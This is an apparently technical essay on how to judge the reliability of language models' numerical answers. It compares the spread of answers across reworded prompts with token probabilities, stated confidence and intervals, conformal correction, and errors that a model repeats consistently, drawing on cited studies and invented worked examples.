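The CV fails in both possible ways in this example. River H has a high CV but a nearly correct middle answer. River C has a low CV although every answer is at least 180 km too short. No cut-off that keeps most of the good answers would exclude River C.

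Ten rivers are far too few for a reliable test. A standard approximation gives the AUROC of 0.79 a standard error of about 0.16, so the true value could easily be 0.5. With a thousand rivers and the same proportion of wrong answers, the standard error would be about 0.015. Even in a large test, the AUROC could be low only because a CV based on three answers is very noisy. Using more templates would show whether the measure improves.

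Real data will also contain many ties, since a model often gives the same number in every wording. For the rank correlation, tied entities share the average of their ranks, and we compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, because the short formula above no longer holds exactly. For the AUROC, a tied pair counts as half. In the results of Arana and colleagues, the model's five answers all agreed for 40 of the 101 wrong answers and 381 of the 419 right ones. If we record only whether the five agreed, each of those 40 wrong answers ties with each of those 381 right ones, and the AUROC is 0.76. A measure with many ties can still be useful, but this one can't rank the answers within the large group that agreed.

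### Testing each kind of quantity separately

Combining all the quantities into one test can create a correlation between CV and error that has nothing to do with individual answers. All the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested had their smallest errors on atomic numbers and their largest on social media followers. If the CVs are also low for atomic numbers and high for followers, the combined test will show a correlation even if the CV does not predict error within any one quantity.

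Here is an invented example with four elements and four celebrities:

| | CVs | Errors, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1%, 3%, 0%, 2% |
| Celebrities | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 60%, 80%, 50%, 70% |

The rank correlation between CV and error is exactly 0 within both the elements and the celebrities, but 0.76 for all eight together. The AUROC for errors above 10% is even more misleading. It is 1 because every celebrity has both a higher CV and a larger error than every element. The CV has only separated elements from celebrities, which anyone can do by reading the question.

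The researcher should therefore calculate each statistic within a list and then average over the lists. The results for each list should be reported too, since the CV may predict error for rivers but not for stadiums. Some lists will have too few wrong answers for a meaningful AUROC, as a list of atomic numbers might with a strong model. These lists are better left out of the average than merged with another list.

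The Cohen's d values in the original study combined all ten lists, so they could in principle have the same problem. But Lehmann and colleagues also give a breakdown by list, which largely matches the combined pattern.

Combining different tasks may have inflated the AUROC that Arana and colleagues reported. Across all tasks, it was 0.75 or higher for three of their four models, but it was 0.68 for mathematics alone and 0.66 for multiple choice. It was 0.96 for the third task, which asked for text that met a rule such as containing no digits. The entropy for that task was calculated from whether each answer passed or failed the rule, so the measure already included whether the answers were correct. It can't be calculated that way when the correct number is unknown, as with a river of unknown length.

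### Allowing for popularity

Differences in fame can create a similar misleading correlation within a single list. Famous rivers probably appear more often in a model's training data, so the model is likely to give their lengths more consistently and more accurately. The CV would then predict error even if it only reflected how famous each river was.

This may not matter to someone who only wants a warning, but popularity is much easier to measure. Lehmann and colleagues used a ranking based on page views, which requires no calls to the model. The CV is worth the extra calls only if it adds information that such a ranking lacks.

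A partial rank correlation estimates how much it adds. If r(C,E) is the rank correlation between the CV and the error, and r(C,P) and r(E,P) are their rank correlations with popularity, the formula is

partial correlation = (r(C,E) − r(C,P) × r(E,P)) / √((1 − r(C,P)²)(1 − r(E,P)²))

Suppose that the CV and the error have a correlation of 0.40, and that their correlations with popularity are −0.5 and −0.6. The partial correlation between the CV and the error, controlling for popularity, is (0.40 − 0.30)/√(0.75 × 0.64), or 0.14. Popularity would then account for most of the original correlation.

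The formula works best when the relationships are roughly linear in the ranks. A simpler check is to divide the rivers into groups of similar popularity, perhaps five, and calculate the AUROC within each. This also shows whether the CV predicts error better for famous or obscure rivers, which a single partial correlation can't show. The same approach works for other properties that may affect both the CV and the error, such as the river's length.

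### Choosing a cut-off

A user needs a rule, such as checking any number with a CV above 0.10. In the table of ten rivers, this rule flags G, H, I and J. It catches three of the four errors above 10% and raises one false alarm. A cut-off of 0.20 catches only two of these errors but raises no false alarms. The better choice depends on how much effort it takes to check a number and how much harm a wrong one would do.

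Whatever the criterion, the cut-off that looks best on one set of rivers will usually do worse on new ones, because it partly fits chance features of that set. The researcher should choose the cut-off on half of the rivers and measure its performance on the other half. All the answers about a river must stay in the same half, because otherwise the second half would not be a fair test.

The same rule applies to the choice of templates, the number of answers and the measure of spread, because trying many combinations and reporting the best one also exaggerates the result. Gao and colleagues chose their settings on 30 randomly selected questions and repeated this five times with different selections. In an example with GPT-4, three selections led to the same settings and a calibration error of 0.082, while the other two led to different settings and errors of 0.102 and 0.103. Thirty questions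 can therefore be enough to find reasonable settings, but the test that follows needs many more.

A cut-off also applies only to the model and templates used to set it. Larger models tend to have lower CVs, so a cut-off of 0.10 that works for an 8-billion-parameter model may flag almost none of a much larger model's answers. The researcher should run the test again after switching models.

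## Comparing the spread with token probabilities and stated confidence

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence in a number without paraphrasing the prompt, either by reading the probabilities the model gave the number's tokens or by asking the model how sure it is. Either method can take a single call, but both measure something different from the CV and can rank the same answers differently.

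### The probability of a number

The probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Take the length of the Nile, for which reference works give several figures, and a model that writes one digit at a time. Suppose that the first digit is certain to be 6, the second is 6 with a probability of 0.7, the third is then 5 with a probability of 0.57, and the last is then certain to be 0. The probability of 6650 is

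1 × 0.7 × 0.57 × 1 ≈ 0.40

Other models group up to three digits in a token. Such a model might write "665" with a probability of 0.40 and then "0" with a probability of 1. Both models give 6650 a probability of 0.40, but a script that reads only the first token would report a confidence of 1 for one model and 0.40 for the other.

The digits 665 could be a complete answer or the start of 6650, so the probability of the answer 665 also depends on the probability that the next token is not another digit.

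Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable number, because it picks one token at a time. Suppose a model writes one digit per token and gives 7000 a probability of 0.40, 6650 a probability of 0.35 and 6700 a probability of 0.25. The first digit is then 6 with a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding starts with 6 and ends at 6650, although 7000 is more probable.

Formatting can split the probability too. "6650" and "6,650" are different strings for the same length. If each has a probability of 0.45, the model gives that length a probability of 0.9, but a researcher who looks at only one string will see half of that. The researcher can ask for one format and add up the probabilities of any equivalent forms that remain. The CV avoids this problem because the program that extracts the numbers turns both strings into 6650.

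### Perplexity

Perplexity turns the probabilities of a reply's tokens into an average per token. If the reply has N tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_N and their product is P,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N) = P^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as unsure about each token as if choosing between two equally probable ones.

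Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens because it averages over them. A number with a total probability of 0.40 has a perplexity of 2.5 if it is one token and 1.26 if it is four. If the number is in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens are all certain, the sentence has a perplexity of 1.10. Perplexities from models that split digits differently are therefore not comparable.

Even within one model, a longer reply can have a lower perplexity than a more probable one. Suppose one wording of the prompt produces "6650" in two tokens with a total probability of 0.45, and another produces "6,700 km" in five tokens with a total probability of 0.30. The perplexities are 1.49 and 1.27, so choosing the reply with the lower perplexity would select the second.

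Lehmann and colleagues used perplexity to pick one of a model's three answers because the CV describes only the set as a whole. They asked for short answers, which should have limited the effect of length on that choice. Perplexity and the CV can easily disagree. If a model answers 500, 1000 and 1500 km and gives the tokens of "1000" probabilities close to 1, that answer has a very low perplexity, even though the three answers have a CV of 0.41.

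### Where probability and spread disagree

Here are two invented distributions over possible answers. The last column divides the standard deviation of the whole distribution by its mean:

| Possible answers and their probabilities | Top probability | Entropy | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6650 km (0.4), 6695 km (0.3), 6700 km (0.3) | 0.4 | 1.09 | 0.0035 |
| 3000 km (0.9), 30,000 km (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.42 |

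The first answer's three candidates lie within 1% of one another, so the choice among them hardly matters to anyone who wants the length of the Nile. The second answer has a 10% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. Yet the first looks unreliable and the second much safer when judged by top probability, which ignores the distance between candidates. Entropy also ignores distance and ranks the two answers the same way.

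The CV increases with the distance between answers, but only if the distant number appears among them. Three answers sampled from the second distribution will all be 3000 km 73% of the time, giving a CV of 0. Another 24% of the time, exactly one of them will be 30,000 km, giving a CV of 1.06. Greedy decoding would probably give 3000 km for every template. A CV from three templates will therefore usually miss a risk that the token probabilities show in one call.

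The probability of a single number doesn't show how far away the alternatives are, but a researcher who has the probabilities of all the plausible numbers can use them to calculate the numbers' standard deviation, as in the table. With an open-weight model, the researcher can get these probabilities by following every branch whose probability exceeds some small limit, such as 0.01, and listing the numbers at the ends. Commercial services generally show at most a few alternatives at each step.

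### Stated percentages

A model can also state its confidence when asked, as a probability between 0 and 1, a rating out of 10, or a phrase such as "highly likely".

A percentage confidence in a measured quantity is ambiguous without a tolerance. If a model gives a river's length as 1000 km with 80% confidence, the 80% could refer to exactly 1000 km, which is almost never right, or to roughly 1000 km. Asking "How likely is it that the true length is within 10% of your answer?" removes the ambiguity, but the reply still doesn't show how far off the answer might be if the true length is outside that range.

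*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a richer version of stated confidence called the verbalized probability distribution. The model lists several candidate answers, adds "None of the above", and assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. For a river's length, the candidates could be ranges, such as under 500 km, 500 to 1000 km and over 1000 km. The result would then roughly reflect numeric distance.

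### Stated intervals

An interval is a more natural way to state confidence in a number. A model's 90% intervals should contain the true value about nine times in ten, which is easy to check.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) checked this with FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 questions from Science Olympiad contests that ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only the power of ten, which is 13 for the pennies. The models had to reply with two whole-number exponents, so an answer of 12 and 14 means "between 10¹² and 10¹⁴". Half the questions were for fitting corrections and half for testing.

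The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the text, but a version of Grok 4 in the table of scores). Their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Three open-weight models were also overconfident. All were small or cheap even in 2025, so newer models may well do better.

The confidence level requested in the prompt had almost no effect on how often GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the correct answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals, and 64% for 99% intervals. The stated coverage of such a model's intervals therefore can't be trusted at any confidence level.

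Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler score, for which lower is better:

score = width + (2/α) × distance of the true value from the interval

Here α is the permitted share of misses, 0.10 for a 90% interval and 0.01 for a 99% interval, and distances are in powers of ten. If the interval runs from 10³ to 10⁵ and the answer is 10⁶, the score is 2 + 20 = 22 at the 90% level and 2 + 200 = 202 at the 99% level. GPT-4o mini scored 238 at the 99% level, which implies that the answers it missed were about three powers of ten outside the interval on average, although a few very large errors could account for much of this.

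### The conformal correction

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses past misses to decide how much wider future intervals should be. It has three steps:

1. For each training question, measure how far the answer y lies outside the interval from L to U, using s = max(L − y, y − U). The value is negative if the answer is inside.
2. Sort the n values and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
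3. Extend every new interval by that amount at both ends.

With 500 training questions and a 99% target, the position is 0.99 × 501, rounded up to 496, so the correction is the fifth-largest miss. If the new questions resemble the training questions (formally, if the two sets are exchangeable), the corrected intervals contain the answer at least 99% of the time, however bad the original intervals were.

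The correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage. It also lowered the average Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% for the last.)

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all questions. It widens every interval by the same amount, whether the model knows the answer well or is guessing. It therefore doesn't show which numbers to distrust, while the main purpose of the CV is to rank them by how far they can be trusted.

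### Why the intervals might be too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel, in which the model has inferred a full distribution F for the answer, but each reply draws on only a slice of it. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between replies. The model then gives an interval as if the slice were the whole distribution.

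An interval that should cover a share 1 − α of F then covers only (1 − α)β. If β is 0.65 and F is accurate, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o mini's coverage is fairly close, at 63%, 59% and 64%, but a model that gave much the same interval whatever level the prompt requested would produce similar figures.

The theory also suggests a remedy that does not require knowing β. Suppose that a slice starts at position I in F, where I is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The lower end of the model's interval is then at position I + αβ/2. Over many replies, the α/2 quantile of I is (α/2)(1 − β), so the α/2 quantile of the lower ends is at

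(α/2)(1 − β) + αβ/2 = α/2

This is exactly where the lower end should have been, and the same argument works for the upper end. For a 90% interval, someone could ask the question 100 times and take roughly the fifth-lowest lower end and the fifth-highest upper end. Epstein and colleagues prove this result under their assumptions but report no test of it on a model. Even if the method works, it recovers only the model's belief, F, which may be wrong.

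If the theory is right, the variation between replies contains information that any single interval lacks. In the extreme case, where β is close to 0, each reply is effectively one random draw from F, so measuring the spread of several replies, as the CV does, would be a sensible way to estimate the width of F.

### Reading the distribution from the tokens

FermiEval's answers are exponents, and many are short enough to fit in a single token, so Epstein and colleagues could recover a distribution from token probabilities. They told GPT-4o mini to reply with only an integer, read the 20 most probable first tokens, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They collected integers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the target, and used the smallest and largest as the ends of an interval. The services for the other two models did not reveal enough tokens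 for this method.

For GPT-4o mini, the results were as follows. The last three columns are Winkler scores:

| Level requested | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token interval | Score, stated | Score, stated and corrected | Score, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

The token intervals captured far more answers than the stated ones, so the model's probabilities evidently reflected uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. But the token intervals scored worse at the 90% level, presumably because many were too wide. The conformal correction outperformed the token intervals throughout.

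This shortcut works only if the answer fits in one token. For a river of 6650 km, the first token might be "6" or "665", and neither gives the length. Negative exponents could cause the same problem if the model writes the minus sign as a separate token. For ordinary quantities, a researcher could ask for the answer as a power of ten, but that would hide the difference between 1000 km and 2000 km.

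Reasoning before the answer makes token probabilities less informative. If the reasoning arrives at 6650 km, the model will repeat that number with a probability close to 1. If 40% of its reasoning runs end at 6650, 30% at 6695 and 30% at 6700, the entropy over all runs is 1.09, but within any single run it is near 0. Epstein and colleagues call this drop the tunnel index, and recommend averaging over several runs to avoid the false confidence. Averaging requires several calls to the model, as a CV does.

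### Why a CV is not an interval

The standard deviation describes how the answers vary around their own mean, which may be wrong. If the answers are normally distributed, a CV of 0.05 means that about 95% of them are within two standard deviations, or 10%, of the mean, but it doesn't mean that the true value is probably in that range.

In the earlier table of ten invented rivers, the answers for river C were 580, 600 and 620 km. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 567 to 633 km. The true length was 800 km, 12.2 standard deviations from the mean. For each of the other nine rivers, the true length was within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean.

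Conformal prediction can find a multiplier that works better than 2. The researcher divides each error by the standard deviation of the answers, then sorts the ratios in the same way as the misses in FermiEval. (River A had no spread and no error, so its ratio counts as 0.) With ten rivers, an 80% interval uses the ninth-smallest ratio, 1.47, and a 90% interval uses the largest, 12.2. If the answers for a new river are 250, 500 and 750 km, its 80% interval is 200 to 800 km, which seems reasonable, but its 90% interval is −2000 to 3000 km. The ratio of 12.2 comes from one river whose answers were nearly identical but wrong, and it makes the 90% interval useless for every river with a high CV.

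A multiplier also cannot widen the interval when the CV is 0, because the interval has no width. Adding a fixed margin, as Epstein and colleagues do, solves that problem. A margin added on a logarithmic scale is the same percentage for every river. A few hundred calibration rivers would give much more stable margins than ten.

### Whether confidence scores survive rewording

Stated confidence and token probabilities can also change with the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* measures how much they change, using ten ways of scoring confidence on 11 models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four open-ended datasets. The methods include token probabilities, stated confidence, and classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

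For each question, the experimenters varied only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They then calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores, which range from 0 to 1, across the prompts that produced the same answer as the default prompt. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation, so it equals 1 when the confidence scores never change.

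Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.986, meaning it typically varied by little more than one percentage point. The probability of the full reply was less stable, at 0.94 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. But when the experimenters varied the request for confidence instead, the robustness of stated confidence fell to 0.913, and its average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. The seven versions of that request used different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked the model to pick a phrase such as "Almost Certain". Anyone who uses stated confidence should therefore keep the wording and scale of the request the same.

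The average also hides some extreme cases. In one, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters had to name the element with the symbol Ti. It gave the same answer under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

Robustness is of little use if a score hardly ever changes, so the framework also measures sensitivity, which is how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence had a sensitivity between 0.03 and 0.08 on the four datasets, meaning the models gave nearly the same confidence whichever answer they produced.

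This framework doesn't cover consistency methods such as the CV, because it compares the scores of individual replies and those methods need several replies to produce one score. The analysis also dropped instructions that changed the model's answer from the default, which are the cases in which a CV would be most informative. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities from famous to obscure, only 64% of the instructions produced the same answer as the default.

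A researcher with six templates can run a comparable test on the CV by calculating one CV from the first three and another from the other three, then checking whether the two rank the rivers in a similar order. If they don't, the CV depends too much on the choice of templates, or three answers are too few.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

In the same experiments, the probability of the full reply separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Averaged over the models, its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.66 on PopQA and 0.70 against 0.60 on TriviaQA. For GPT-4o, however, stated confidence was slightly better, at 0.70 against 0.68 over all four datasets, so the advantage of token probabilities may depend on the model.

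*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence in each answer with the probability of the chosen option. The study tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered up to 200 questions from each of eight tasks with fixed answer options and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

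Across individual questions, the correlation between the two signals averaged only 0.135, a size that accounts for less than 2% of the variation. When Zhang and colleagues compared the signals' averages over whole tasks, the correlation was 0.48. That figure doesn't help decide which answers to trust, because it mostly reflects differences between models and tasks.

Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, so the ratings varied too little to correlate well with other measures. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, were more overconfident than base models. Their ratings had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the token probabilities. Ratings that varied more tended to track the probabilities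 better, but they could still be far too high.

A weak correlation doesn't show which signal is inaccurate, since token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. The study's tasks were also quite unlike recalling a quantity. Still, its results suggest rechecking a number when the model gives it a high confidence rating but its token probability is low or its CV is high.

Even a poorly calibrated rating can be useful as a weight. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A majority vote was right on 73.1% of questions, and weighting each vote by its rating raised this to 78.3%. This was a small demonstration with one model, so a similar gain may not appear elsewhere. For numbers, the equivalent of a weighted vote would be a weighted median.

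### Paraphrasing against the alternatives

Wang and Zhang's comparison comes closest to showing whether paraphrasing is worth the extra calls. They tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, three of which were open-ended. The sampling methods used five answers per question.

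Two of the methods use paraphrases, namely SPUQ, from Gao and colleagues, and Inv-Entropy, from Song and colleagues. Both received the original question and four rewordings. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

| Method | Calls | TriviaQA | All three open-ended datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 1 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
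| Agreement of the final answer with five answers to one wording (SelfCheckGPT) | 6 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Agreement across five wordings (SPUQ) | 5 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
| Agreement across five wordings (Inv-Entropy) | 5 | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five answers | 5 | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged over five answers | 5 | 0.840 | 0.825 |

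(The calls are those that produce answers, and leave out any needed to write the paraphrases.)

On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the two paraphrase methods did better than all nine sampling methods that repeated one wording. This agrees with Cox and colleagues' results on the same kind of question. The advantage disappeared on the other datasets. On CoQA, where each question belongs to a conversation about a passage, SPUQ's AUROC was 0.728 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.763. Rewording a question could easily obscure its connection to the conversation, although the study did not test this explanation. Questions about rivers and buildings are much more like those in TriviaQA.

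More surprisingly, stated confidence did well after averaging. A single rating was the weakest signal in the table, but the average of five beat every method based on agreement alone. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were chosen, since the averaged methods picked the answer with the highest average confidence, while the agreement methods used a separate low-temperature answer. Still, a researcher already using three or more templates can ask for a confidence rating in each reply with little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a rating did not change accuracy, so it should do little harm to the model's numerical answers.

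Averaging also improved calibration overall. With one rating per answer, Qwen3-4B got about 26% of the questions right on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but its average confidence was about 90%. With five ratings per answer, its calibration error fell from 0.64 to 0.32. In a few cases where the model was nearly always right, averaging made calibration worse. GPT-5 mini's error on CoQA rose from 0.01 to 0.11 because an occasional odd answer lowered its justifiably high confidence.

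Bao and colleagues asked what these signals reveal about the question itself. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong, and calculated its rank correlation with each signal on 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, E2H-AMC and HARP:

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.508 | 0.509 |
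| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average entropy of the tokens | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Disagreement across rewordings tracked difficulty about twice as well as token entropy did. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first two rows cover four models and the others eight. Token entropy was also at a disadvantage because the researchers averaged it over every token of a long solution, and most of those tokens have little to do with the final answer. Averaging over the surrounding words similarly lowers the perplexity of a number inside a sentence.

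The correlation with rewording remained among problems the model had solved, at 0.550 and 0.423. Rewording can therefore change the answer to a hard question even when the model's original answer is right. If the same holds for recalled quantities, the CV will produce false alarms for obscure rivers.

None of these comparisons measured how far apart the numbers were, so they can't show whether the CV beats a simple count of matching answers. A direct test would collect every signal for the same few hundred rivers and compare the AUROCs. With an open-weight model, the greedy answers needed for the CV supply the token probabilities as well. The table shows what each measure requires and where it is most likely to mislead:

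| Measure | Access needed | Calls per question | Sensitive to numeric distance? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV across paraphrases | Text only | One per template, at least three | Yes | Is 0 for a wrong number that every wording produces |
| Probability of the number | Token probabilities | One | No | Looks low when the probability is split among close values or formats |
| Perplexity of the reply | Token probabilities | One | No | Falls when the reply contains more predictable tokens |
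| Distribution recovered from tokens | Probabilities of many alternative tokens | One if the answer is a single token, otherwise several | Yes | Too narrow if the model has already reasoned its way to a number |
| Stated percentage | Text only | One or two | Only through the tolerance in the question | Stays high for almost every answer |
| Stated interval | Text only | One, plus a set of calibration questions | Yes | Much too narrow without correction |

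## Recognising agreement on a wrong number

If a model gives the same wrong number for every wording of a prompt, no formula for the spread will reveal the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it every time someone asks.

### Agreement by chance

Some false agreement is luck. Suppose that a model gives one particular wrong length for a river with probability 0.7 under each wording, independently of its other answers. Three answers will then all be that wrong length with probability 0.7³, or 34%. More wordings reduce the risk, but not by much if the model strongly favours the wrong number:

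| Probability of the wrong number under each wording | 3 wordings | 5 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

These figures assume random sampling. False agreement is probably more common under greedy decoding, because a number with a probability of 0.7 will usually come out every time.

The table also applies only to a single question. If the probability of giving the wrong number averages 0.7 over many rivers but is 1 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest, three answers agree on the wrong number 53% of the time.

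In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent draws can explain agreement on wrong answers. They used five recent open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families and collected four runs of 32 answers to each question, always with the same prompt. They then simulated independent draws, using the wrong answers that the model favoured on each question, as estimated from the other runs. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong.

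The simulation reproduced less of the agreement in existing data from GPT-4.1 models: 81–93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Many people had collected those data using their own prompts, so the most common answer may have changed with the wording. But the models and the method of collection both differed, so either or both could explain the lower figures.

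### What Tan and colleagues found

For each question, Tan and colleagues first took the model's greedy answer. If it was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and inconsistent otherwise. They counted two answers as having the same meaning if each implied the other according to an automatic test.

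Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, whereas self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The comparison covered five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion, on questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

They then tested whether existing methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. P(True) shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is right. These are the ranges of AUROC over both sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

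| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

(The classifier's figures are for training on one set of questions and testing on the other.)

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing, largely because of how the errors were chosen. Suppose a model gives identical answers to 80% of the questions it gets right and varied answers to the other 20%. A self-consistent error ties with the first group and looks more reliable than the second, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The same calculation applies to the CV. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative because both methods still did much worse, even though the errors were not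 selected by those scores.

All of these were text answers sampled from one prompt, so applying the findings to numbers and paraphrases is an inference. Paraphrasing might expose some errors that 15 repeats don't, since Cox and colleagues found new wordings more informative than repeats. But agreement among three greedy answers is a far weaker test than agreement among 16.

Defining a self-consistent error for numbers also requires two thresholds, such as a CV below 0.03 and an error above 10%. River C in the earlier table would count as one, since its three answers were close together but all far too low.

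### Evidence from later studies

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to a test with paraphrases. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 models. When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. This false agreement can persist when the prompt is reworded. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them, though an average of only two or three people tried each one.

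Agreement on a wrong answer may persist less often when the answer is a number. GPQA offers four options, and some of the agreement was on a position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the confident errors often did not converge on a single wrong answer.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters with reasoning on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them equal a, then

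C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if four of six wrong answers are 1400 and the other two are 900 and 2000, C is 12/30, or 0.4. With reasoning on, average C rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). On 500 MATH problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. It also rose when Althoubi compared only problems that the models often got wrong in both modes.

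Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so this is not a reason to turn it off. But a low CV may be weaker evidence of accuracy on the questions a reasoning model still gets wrong. The models had to work out the answers to these problems, and the results may differ for quantities they recall.

### Possible causes

Wrong or outdated figures in the training text are the most natural explanation for agreement on a wrong number, but this is still conjecture. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training data, or biases from later training, could cause self-consistent errors, and they call for controlled experiments. Outdated figures could have the same effect. If most of a model's training text repeats a city's 2011 census result, the model may give that result for 2023 however the question is worded. A researcher can look for this by comparing the answer with older published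 figures.

Indirect evidence suggests that errors have shared sources. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, found that models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A model that answers 1000 km whenever it doesn't know a river's length would have a CV of 0 for every such river. Models have shown a preference for round numbers in other tasks. When *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models for investment advice without web search, 89–100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5, compared with 20% if all whole percentages were equally likely. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar preference in essay grades, with 65 out of 100 the favourite. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when they choose a number freely.

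None of these tasks asked for a fact. *Benford's Curse* (2025) is closer, since it studied wrong answers to numerical problems. It found that small leading digits are much more common than large ones in a training corpus, and that the first wrong digit in models' answers is skewed even more strongly towards small digits. Disabling some of the neurons that favour particular digits corrected some of the errors, which is causal evidence for a digit bias. Whether that bias makes paraphrases agree on a wrong length or population is still conjecture.

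A model can give the same wrong number for every paraphrase because it misreads them all in the same way. The Mississippi is about 3,770 km long, but the river system that includes the Missouri is about 6,000 km. If a model takes every question about the Mississippi's length to mean the system and answers 6,000 km each time, its CV is 0 but its answer is about 60% too high. The ambiguity of the question makes this possible, but how often it happens is unknown.

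**Templates that are too alike.** Lehmann and colleagues ask for a mountain's "height" in two of their three templates and its "altitude" in the third, and all three specify "in meters above sea level". A model could easily treat these as the same question. Song and colleagues' formula predicts a small spread for such small changes, but only an experiment with more varied templates could show how many of the zeros would disappear.

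Sometimes the model is right and the answer key is wrong. Ding found a GPQA question to which the models consistently gave an answer that differed from the key, so a researcher should check the key before counting unanimous answers as errors.

### What a lower CV means when comparing models

A larger model may have a lower average CV because it knows more or because it repeats its errors more firmly. Here are three invented models that each answer questions about 100 rivers:

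| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Wrong, with varied answers | 40 | 15 | 15 |
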